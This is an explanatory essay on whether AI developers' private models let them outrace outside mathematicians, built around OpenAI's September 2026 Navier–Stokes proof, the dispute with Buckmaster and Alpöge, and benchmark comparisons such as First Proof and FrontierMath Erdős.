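# Public and Private Frontier Models in Research Races, and the Disclosure of AI-Assisted Progress

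## What the worry is, and the terms it needs

If a mathematician announces that a commercial AI model has got her halfway through an open problem, she may tip off the company that built it. That company has a stronger model in-house and can finish the problem before she does.

The worry became public in 2026, when companies that build large AI models, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, began to announce solutions to research problems that had been open for decades. In several cases, nobody outside the company could use the model that produced the solution. In May, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known question about arrangements of points. In August, OpenAI credited ten more results to an internal version of Astra, its next major model. In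 September, it published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It had started that work after a rumour about other people's progress. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that a mere rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off an enormous AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians may have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions (statement reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, 2026).

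Tao's version applies to any company with enough computing power. The narrower worry applies only when the company can also use a model that the mathematician cannot buy.

### Public and private models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models that exist at a given time. A public model is one that outside researchers can use, free or for a fee. A private model is available only to its developer or a few people the developer has chosen. News reports usually call such models "internal" or "unreleased".

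Developers have new models before their customers do because a model has to exist before anyone can sell it. They can also use a model before its training ends. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually exact example. The company began training a new model on 28 August, started using it on open problems on 1 September, and switched to a further-trained version partway through. The model was still training when OpenAI announced the result, and the company described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which outside users already had.

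Testing adds to the delay. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Under those terms, Apollo will get access to unreleased models and training checkpoints (saved intermediate states of a model), and will look at how models behave during internal use. OpenAI's staff therefore work with models before customers get them. Other models never reach customers, because a better version replaces them first or the developer decides not to sell them.

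There are also restricted tools. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes computer programs and improves them by a process modelled on evolution. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes it as not publicly available. Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University spent months working with it alongside two DeepMind mathematicians, one of whom also ran it overnight for Jordan Ellenberg on a question about permutations. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and his colleagues used another DeepMind system that is not public, FullProof, to prove a result in algebraic geometry. A mathematician outside the company who knows the right people can therefore get access to a private model, at least for one project.

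Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a company's result came from a stronger model. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI systems answer ten research-level questions. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* said the companies' answers might have relied on unreleased models, better internal scaffolds (software in which several copies of a model check one another's work), or undisclosed help from human mathematicians. For the second round the organisers insisted on running any non-public model themselves. "Otherwise, it's not clear what we're testing," said Abouzaid, one of the organisers.

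### Races, priority and compute

In a research race, two or more parties work on the same problem and most of the credit goes to the first to finish. Priority is recognition for getting a result first. A head start is the time one party has worked on a problem before a competitor begins. To scoop someone is to publish a result before they do, when they were already working on it.

A scoop in this sense need not involve misconduct, since two people can work on the same problem without knowing about each other. But mathematicians consider it bad form to learn that a colleague has promising early results and then sprint to finish first, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* explains. The norm matters because mathematicians share their work well before it is formally published. According to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession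 to see its work taken*, they usually discuss a discovery in seminars and circulate it among experts before the author posts a preprint, and formal peer review comes last. During the early stages, other people know enough to try to finish the work first. If everyone felt free to do that, Understanding AI points out, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was ready for publication.

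Compute is the processing power spent on a task. Outsiders often price it by the tokens, or pieces of text, that a model produces. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted in September. Willison estimated that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. OpenAI executives spoke of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). By contrast, the graduate student Vasiliy Neckrasov pays $200 a month, though he was the most aggressive user of AI among the more than 20 mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed at a congress in July 2026.

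A developer has two separate advantages over an outside researcher, a better model and far more compute. If OpenAI had released its new model on the day it began the September effort, Neckrasov could have used it too, but he could not have run 10,000 copies at once.

An AI-assisted result is one in which an AI model supplied a substantial part of the ideas or the argument. Many such results now come with a Lean formalisation, a proof written as code so that the Lean software can check every step. This matters in a race because a team can show within days that its proof holds, while human referees might need months. But Lean checks only what is in the code. In October 2026 Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*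 reported. Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, but it seems to be a different solution from the one in the paper.

### The argument

With these terms, the worry takes the form of three premises and a conclusion.

1. At any given time, some developers hold models stronger than the public ones.
2. A researcher who discloses progress made with public models shows that a problem is within reach, and also how well those models do on it.
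3. The holder of a stronger model can act on this information faster than the researcher can finish.

Conclusion: disclosure moves the win from the researcher to the developer, so researchers have reason to hold back.

Nothing here requires the developer to read anyone's drafts. An accurate remark over coffee at a conference would be enough.

It is hard to dispute that developers hold stronger models than they sell. In late November 2026, OpenAI published a graph of its models' progress, and thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. How much such a gap matters for research is less clear.

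The premise about disclosure covers two kinds of information. A feasibility signal is information that a problem can now be solved, without the solution. A capability signal is information about how well a particular model performs on hard problems. One announcement can carry both. If a researcher reports that a public model proved the main lemma but could not finish the proof, a competitor learns that the rest may be within reach and can guess how far a stronger model would get. AI companies see some value in capability signals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing the company's internal measurements "took some consideration" because they show competitors where it stands, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

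Still, a signal does harm only if it changes what the competitor does. Tao told Quanta Magazine that current models are very good at searching big lists of problems for easy ones. If a developer already tries each new model on every famous open problem, a researcher gains little by keeping quiet about one of them. She gains more if her problem is obscure, or if she has found an unexpected approach to a famous one.

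The premise about speed compares the time the developer needs to get from tip to proof with the time the researcher still needs. A stronger model does not guarantee that the company finishes first, since a researcher who is a week from finishing beats a company that needs a month. But the company's time can be very short. In September OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours. Tao gave another example in a post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026). Mathematicians had known for years that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. On 31 August Stadlmann released a preprint that lowered the figure to 240, and by 3 and 4 September several AI companies were racing to announce improvements of their own. Stadlmann had already published and has priority for 240, but the companies took the follow-up work, which the inventor of a new method can usually expect some time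 to pursue. Stadlmann's head start lasted three or four days, whether the companies used private models or public ones.

Even if all three premises hold, they concern only what a developer can do, so the conclusion also requires a motive. Publicity is an obvious one, since solving a famous problem helps promote a product that is supposed to be intelligent. The MIT mathematician Drew Sutherland suggested to The Washington Post that some AI companies focus on mathematics because it is a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence. But a company that sells its models to researchers also has a commercial reason not to race them. The conclusion gives researchers a reason to hold back, but other reasons, such as the help that colleagues can offer on unfinished work, may outweigh it.

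### Who wins, who deserves credit, and what is good for the field

People who argue about these cases often conflate three questions whose answers can differ for the same event: who can win a research race, who ought to get the credit, and what is good for the field.

Who can win a research race is a factual question about models, compute and head starts. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from credit. The society wrote that questions of authorship and credit will need to be resolved, and called it "a major problem" for open science and equal opportunities that OpenAI's model is not generally accessible.

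Finishing first does not settle who deserves the credit. The European Mathematical Society stressed that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy close to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and OpenAI said that it does not intend to claim the prize money. Giving those three most of the credit would not have changed how fast the private model finished. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, an open letter of June 2026 with more than 3,000 signatories, states that results belong to specific authors, who take credit for them and answer for their correctness. It also states that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. A mathematician could fully accept that principle and still see nothing wrong with using a private model to find a proof, because the principle only concerns understanding one.

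AI assistance makes credit harder to assign even without a race. Vakil's group got the idea for its general theorem from reading the model's elegant proof of a simpler case. "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?" he asked Quanta Magazine.

What is good for the field is a separate question, and the clearest illustration predates AI. Early in his career, William Thurston proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but did much less to explain the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the area and, as Understanding AI retells it, the subfield died. Thurston had no secret tools, and nobody questioned his priority. Tao sees a similar danger in AI proofs. He told CNN, in *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, that the experience is like jumping from the first ten minutes of a film to the last ten. If he is right, a proof that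 nobody understands does this damage whether it comes from a private model or from one that anyone can rent. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more hopeful. He imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides to explain them, and expects that mathematicians would be thrilled and start working to understand it right away.

The argument about disclosure also concerns the whole field. A researcher who keeps quiet about her progress may be sensibly protecting her own priority, but if enough researchers do the same, the field loses the seminars and half-finished ideas that everyone relies on.

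### Why the cases come from mathematics

Most of the known cases are mathematical, for practical reasons. Anyone with the training can check a proof, so a result counts even if it comes from a model that nobody else can run. The blog post *A Modest Proposal* contrasts this with experimental science, where others must be able to repeat the experiment. Mathematicians also publish their open problems, often in lists, so a company can pick a target without knowing the area well. And the runs are short. Tao, Gómez-Serrano and their DeepMind colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a new problem every day or two, 67 in all, and slightly improved the best known answer to 23 of them. In biology or chemistry, work with a private model would usually have to wait for laboratory results, so a head start probably protects a researcher for longer.

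## The Navier–Stokes race of September 2026

Both sides published accounts of the September race, so outsiders can follow most of that week day by day. Tristan Buckmaster, who studies fluid equations at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on the technical staff of Anthropic, had spent a year on a closely related problem. OpenAI heard a rumour about their work, used a private model to work on the most famous open problems in mathematics, and within four days had a proof of the result the pair had been pursuing.

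### The problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid, meaning one that cannot be squeezed into a smaller volume, they read

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here *u* is the velocity of the fluid at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any external force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves. The velocity appears twice in the term (*u*·∇)*u*, so the motion feeds back on itself, and small swirls can grow stronger.

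Mathematicians want to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. The alternative is a blowup, or singularity, in which the speed at some point goes to infinity in finite time. Real water never does this, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a rough, generalised sense, but he could not show that they stay smooth. The main quantity mathematicians can bound is the fluid's total energy. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, that bound is too weak to rule out the flow squeezing into ever smaller and faster whirls.

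In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, contains four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In statements A and B, flows without an outside force stay smooth forever, in unbounded space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). In statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a flow can break down in those same two settings.

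A forced blowup therefore solves the prize problem as written, but leaves open whether a fluid can blow up on its own. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* noted that most experts write the problem without the force because they had assumed it made no difference. Some may regard a forced solution as a loophole.

The problem is still hard. It is easy to choose a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and let *f* be whatever is left over, but that force normally blows up too. A solution needs a flow for which the large terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth while the speed goes to infinity.

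The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations with the viscosity set to zero. Researchers often work on both in parallel, but a result about one does not automatically apply to the other, because even a tiny amount of viscosity changes how a fluid behaves.

Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University, found a way to construct forced blowups by hand. They stack infinitely many layers of flow, each a small, localised ripple on top of the last. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that the coarser flow amplifies each finer ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely disturbs the coarser flow. The ripple then takes over just in time for the next layer to begin. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of these forces can be rough. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a blowup for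 a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. To meet the terms of the prize, a construction had to keep the total force smooth and include viscosity.

Few people were trying the forced route. Most of the field had followed a computer-assisted approach that grew out of a 2013 result by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else on the forced route, and he later gave this as a reason for his suspicions.

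### From August to the two releases

Buckmaster and Alpöge tried to extend the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa programme from rough forces to smooth ones. Buckmaster says they used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Late in the project they added another model, Astra, but only to write up and audit their arguments.

For most of the year progress was slow. They improved preliminary results and got as far as a blowup for fluid seeping through a porous material. On 15 August, they obtained blowups with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids that rise or sink as their density varies. They verified the machine-written proof in Lean on 22 August. Buckmaster called the first version that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and the two of them began working around the clock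 to understand it and make it readable.

On Tuesday 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They decided to try their new internal model on every open one, along with a few other important problems. The agents finished on 5 September after about 88 hours, so the first must have been running by the morning of 2 September.

According to OpenAI's account of the run, the agents worked in groups and could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B and others C and D. Staff also set "easier" problems, including the Euler equations without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, which surprised the researchers and persuaded them that Navier–Stokes was now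 the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to work from. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. If the Euler group started at the same time as the others, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes took less than two days.

Meanwhile Buckmaster had heard the rumour too. On 2 September a colleague at his institute emailed him about a rumour that Anthropic had solved a major open problem. The colleague had heard it from an analyst in Britain, who had heard it from somebody else. Alpöge had also received tips that somebody had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. On Thursday 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a prominent mathematician at the company. He said that the rumour was probably about him, that people were confused about which problem he had solved, and that the work was a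 personal collaboration rather than an Anthropic project. He added that he and Alpöge would shortly post the paper and the formalisation together.

The OpenAI mathematician answered the same day. According to Buckmaster, the mathematician asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing, and offered computing power. OpenAI's agents were already running. On Friday the company asked to meet that day, but Buckmaster again suggested the following week. The agents reached their proof on Saturday. The public GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce the Lean version.

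On Sunday 6 September OpenAI asked Buckmaster whether he could meet that day. He spoke twice that afternoon with the mathematician he had written to and with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team. They told him that an internal model had proved blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations in about 100 pages. Alpöge was not on the calls.

At 11:58 p.m. New York time on Monday, Buckmaster posted the pair's three results with a statement about the calls. He and Alpöge also believed they had a blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but they held it back because Lean had not finished checking it. OpenAI announced its own proof about twelve hours later, on a call with reporters. No outsider had yet been able to read it, according to the headline of Stan (2026), *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. The company released the paper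 and the Lean code the same day, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

The two accounts agree that OpenAI sent its first prompt after it had heard about the pair's work, which is the most important point about the order of events. They differ on when contact began. OpenAI writes that it reached out on 6 September, once its proof was complete and verified, and does not mention the exchange that Buckmaster dates to 3 September. If his dates are right, someone at OpenAI knew two days before the agents finished that an outside mathematician was about to publish and that he thought the rumour was about him. OpenAI says only that it "later realized" whom the rumour concerned.

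### What the two sides dispute

Buckmaster says that OpenAI first showed him a single prompt and told him that the model had been given only the problem statement. Bubeck had told Alpöge that there was "very little human input". Buckmaster says that during the calls, colleagues sent Bubeck corrections over an internal chat, and he learned that a team had tried several approaches and set easier problems first, and that the prompt he had seen was written with the help of Codex.

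OpenAI's published description is much closer to this second picture. Besides choosing the problems and moving the agents around, its staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof received such guidance. OpenAI adds that these follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so on its account people steered the search without supplying the mathematics. The European Mathematical Society noted that the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together. There is thus little disagreement about whether people directed the run, and the remaining disagreement is about whether OpenAI was candid about it on the phone.

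The two sides also give different accounts of the offers. Buckmaster says there were two. Under the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an internal OpenAI model had solved the problem. He alleges that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. He also alleges that when he said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

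OpenAI says that in the same conversations it offered to release the results together and recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement. It also says it offered to show them all its prompts and, later, the proof. Its account does not mention authorship. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI denied Buckmaster's allegations, but a general denial does not establish who said what on a call with three people. Buckmaster turned down both offers. The results still came out a few hours apart, in the order proposed in the first offer.

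The hardest dispute to settle is about the methods. OpenAI says that the proofs "differ significantly", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appear to be different, according to Axios. At the press briefing, however, Bubeck distinguished between the two problems. According to Scientific American, he said that OpenAI's model had solved Euler by totally different means from the pair's. For the full Navier–Stokes problem, the magazine wrote, OpenAI's solution used a method similar to theirs.

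These statements can be reconciled. The Euler results are different theorems, because the pair's requires an outside force and OpenAI's does not. For Navier–Stokes, two proofs can share a strategy and still differ in almost every estimate. Quanta Magazine found that both teams had relied heavily on public papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Buckmaster argues that the forced route "is not the direction one arrives at in a few days" from the problem statement alone. Only a handful of people had taken it seriously, and he says OpenAI's team had started with the unforced problem. But OpenAI's agents also had a stored copy of the internet, where they could find the Spanish mathematicians' work, and statements C and D mention the force. The similarity between the proofs is therefore weak evidence that anything beyond the rumour leaked.

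OpenAI does not say when the individual groups, including those working on C and D, started. If the C and D groups were running from the first day, OpenAI was working on the forced problem before Buckmaster wrote to anyone there. If staff added them on 3 or 4 September, his suspicion would be harder to dismiss. Bubeck told reporters that the company "did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". OpenAI also says that an internal investigation has ruled out the possibility that the pair's Codex drafts entered its training data.

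### Papers released too early

In his email of 3 September, Buckmaster told OpenAI that he and Alpöge had decided not to rush out a Lean certificate with an unpolished preprint. They wanted people to first read a mathematical argument presented in the normal way. Four days later they released almost exactly what they had wanted to avoid. Buckmaster apologised for the papers and wrote that the Euler one "can only be described as AI slop". He and Alpöge would have preferred to spend weeks making the proofs readable. Tao, who got Buckmaster to explain the key ideas over the phone, also wrote that the pair had released far earlier than planned because of outside events.

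The write-up matters more here than for an ordinary theorem because Lean had already confirmed the Euler proof. The weeks of rewriting would have added little certainty, but they would have produced an explanation of why the proof works, which is the part other mathematicians can use. Because of the race, the field went without that explanation, at least for a while.

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* called this stronger than OpenAI's September result. According to *אחרי סערת OpenAI* in the Israeli newspaper Globes, the pair had again rushed out a paper before its final edit, for fear that other researchers would get there first.

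OpenAI also worked fast. On Sunday it told Buckmaster that its proof was about 100 pages long, but the published version was 166 pages, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Nobody outside the company has shown that haste harmed the proof. But the team had little time to compare such a long paper with its Lean code, and the two turned out not to match.

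### What has been checked

On 11 September the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have won general acceptance and to have been in print for at least two years, so a formal decision cannot come before late 2028.

Confidence in the result comes from Lean, which checks only the code. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the intended one and, if they want to rely on the written paper, that the code follows the paper's argument.

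Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain how the mismatch between OpenAI's code and its paper could arise, beginning with a toy example. It is true that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but they wrote a false proof of this, using the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of the correct (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that the code had passed could conclude that the false proof was sound.

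This can happen because the AI starts from a written proof and keeps revising its Lean version until the software accepts it, and no step compares the accepted version with the original. If the original contains an error, the AI can get its Lean version accepted only by finding a different argument.

In OpenAI's paper they give two worked examples. One is an estimate that controls how wildly the solution of an auxiliary equation can vary, given how wildly its input *F* varies:

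$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The subscript on each norm is the number of derivatives it takes into account. Controlling *m* derivatives of the solution requires four extra derivatives of the input in the paper and five in the Lean code. Both arguments sum contributions from infinitely many frequencies. In the paper, these contributions shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, which is just fast enough for the sum to stay finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative of the input. At this step, the paper therefore claims a stronger bound than the code proves.

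The other example is in the part of the proof that shows that two solutions of the constructed problem must have the same velocity. The paper cites a known theorem at this point, which the Lean proof does not use. The Lean proof instead uses a different argument to reach a different bound, which contains an additional quantity.

Bastounis and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra compare the texts, and it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. They write that checking the examples by hand was slow and delicate. They expect similar problems in OpenAI's Euler proof, though their examination of it is only preliminary.

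The missing derivative does not undermine the theorem, because Lean accepted a complete proof that uses the weaker estimate. The authors make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They say it still needs ordinary peer review because the Lean check covers a different argument. About two months after the announcement, when mathematicians were still trying to follow the paper, Hindustan Times reported OpenAI's response that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

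Nobody else can fully check the result in the pair's November paper until they release the file of numerical data it depends on. Hindustan Times knew of no check by anyone outside the team when it published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* on 25 November. OpenAI's forced blowup is therefore much better supported than the pair's unforced one, although the unforced one would be the greater achievement.

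### How well the case fits the argument

OpenAI plainly had a stronger model than the one it sold, but it is less clear whether its competitors had only public models. Buckmaster gave version names for the OpenAI models but not for Claude, and as an Anthropic employee Alpöge may have been able to use versions that customers could not. Buckmaster has said that he pays for his group's tools from his own research funds and that neither employer was officially involved. This makes an Anthropic project unlikely, but it does not establish which version of Claude Alpöge used. The version matters because Alpöge sent the first machine-written proof, so Claude may well have done the decisive work. Anthropic declined to comment on his later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. If he used an unreleased Claude, the race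 was between two private models and is weaker evidence of how a researcher with only public models would fare.

The premise about disclosure fits less well. Buckmaster and Alpöge had disclosed nothing in public. They had chosen their route quietly, and word got out anyway. The rumour was also wrong in several ways. OpenAI heard that two Millennium problems had fallen, when the pair had solved neither of them. Altman heard that Anthropic's models had done it, when by Buckmaster's account this was a private collaboration that used several companies' models. (Alpöge did go on to claim two Millennium problems, one of them with Buckmaster, but only in late November.)

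The rumour was false but still prompted OpenAI's run. Axios quoted Altman as saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumour was a capability signal, since he was reacting to what a competitor's model could apparently do. It was a poor feasibility signal, because OpenAI says it did not learn from the rumour which problem to attack. OpenAI tried all of them and chose Navier–Stokes after its own agents had solved Euler. Buckmaster suspects that the company knew more than this. If the tips that Alpöge heard about included the word "forced", OpenAI had a far more useful hint than it has acknowledged.

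The rumour may also have mattered less than it seems. OpenAI gives a second reason for the run, the sudden improvement in its new model, and a company with such a model would probably have tried it on the Millennium problems before long. In that case the rumour only changed when the run happened. A delay of a few weeks would still have helped Buckmaster and Alpöge, who could have published their Euler work properly and continued towards Navier–Stokes. But they were already keeping quiet, so secrecy could not have given them that extra time.

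The case supports the worry best on speed. The pair had worked on the programme for a year and had held their Euler proof for about two and a half weeks when OpenAI began. OpenAI still reached the forced Navier–Stokes result first, and it also reached the unforced Euler result, which Buckmaster had hoped to approach next. But OpenAI also had 10,000 agents that it could move between problems at will, so its speed does not show that the private model made the difference. OpenAI does recognise the pair's priority for forced Euler, the one major result they had finished and verified before the rumour spread.

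## How far private models are ahead of public ones

OpenAI is not the only developer with a private model. Anthropic has an unreleased research version of Claude, which Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists among recent advances in AI-driven mathematics. It is less clear how much of a developer's success in a race comes from the private model, because a developer can have four separate advantages over an outside researcher:

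- a better model;
- more compute;
- better organisation of many agents working at once;
- staff who choose which problems to try and when to give up on them.

How to close the gap depends on its main cause. If the cause is the model, releasing models sooner would close the gap. If it is compute, somebody would also have to pay for researchers' tokens. Researchers can copy software for organising agents, and an expert may choose problems better than the company does.

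OpenAI had all four advantages in the Navier–Stokes run, so that case cannot separate them. Other tests come closer.

### The model on its own

The February 2026 challenge *First Proof* was an early test of this kind. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took the ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one but had kept the questions and answers off the internet, so no model could have seen a solution in training. They kept the answers encrypted until the week-long challenge ended.

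OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten First Proof problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates, based on feedback from experts, that at least five of the model's proofs have a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had at first counted a sixth, for problem 2, but withdrew that claim after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. The organisers did not grade the entries, so neither OpenAI nor the public models have an official score. Litt had forecast two or three clearly correct answers from public models.

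The conditions were also loose. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. An article quoted in a blog introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* reports that the rules forbade human mathematical input and that several entries seemed to contain it. The organisers later wrote in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that they had enforced no rules on how people should engage with the problems.

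The most useful comparison from that week is between versions of OpenAI's model, which was still in training. An early version solved problems 9 and 10. As training continued, the model solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. The staff and the problems stayed the same, so the gain seems to come from a better model. But the later versions also benefited from hints drawn from earlier attempts, and some of the gain may come from trying again.

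The second round was much stricter. The organisers ran every system themselves, and thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls a public model and manages its work. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system got six of the ten problems right. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the number as "six or seven".

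This round of First Proof tested only models that were publicly accessible as of 28 May, according to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). The organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal models, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. First Proof therefore never compared private and public models under the same conditions. Public systems in June did about as well as OpenAI's private model did in February, but the problems and graders were different, so these results don't establish that private models were about four months ahead.

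Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, ran the cleanest test. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked those he thought most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI model had one attempt to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, within limits of $300 in spending and 72 hours of work. All the models ran in the same software, without internet access or human help.

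A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Every model had the same budget, software and problems, so the test isolates the effect of the model. But Astra's two successes to Sol's zero is a small difference. If the models were equally good and the two successes fell between them at random, Astra would get both about a quarter of the time. The repeat attempts are stronger evidence that Astra is better. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra solved one of the two problems in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, and never needed more than $271. Every other model failed on both problems with a budget of $300. Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so Sol failed even though the same budget bought it roughly twice as many.

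Epoch's software undercounted Astra's spending because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the software used Sol's rates instead. The attempts that failed when they ran out of money had actually spent between $545 and $572, nearly double the intended budget. Epoch corrected for this by not counting a third solution, which had cost $405.

A larger caveat is that success on the test depends on skill in Lean as well as in mathematics. The written proof of OpenAI's unit distance result took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A losing model may have found an argument but used up its budget before formalising it.

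The models are close in general capability. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra 166 points on Epoch's general capabilities index, compared with 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. But a research race is usually about a single problem, which a slightly better model can solve every time while the others fail.

### What more compute adds

Epoch then gave Astra larger budgets, varied the software and tried most problems several times. The total cost was more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run, and the number of solved problems rose from two to five.

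| Erdős problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | prime factors of sums of pairs | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | trees that a dense enough network must contain | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
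| 571 | growth rates of networks that avoid a given pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. He dated it to 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Take the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Any two different selections from this list have different sums. With *n* such numbers the largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹, and Erdős asked whether any other set with the same property can do much better. He conjectured that the largest number *N* must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ:

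$$N \ge c\cdot 2^{n} \quad \text{for some constant } c>0.$$

Astra showed that no such constant exists, because for any fraction, however small, some set with a large enough *n* falls below it. Solving this old problem cost $405 on one attempt and $1,384 on another.

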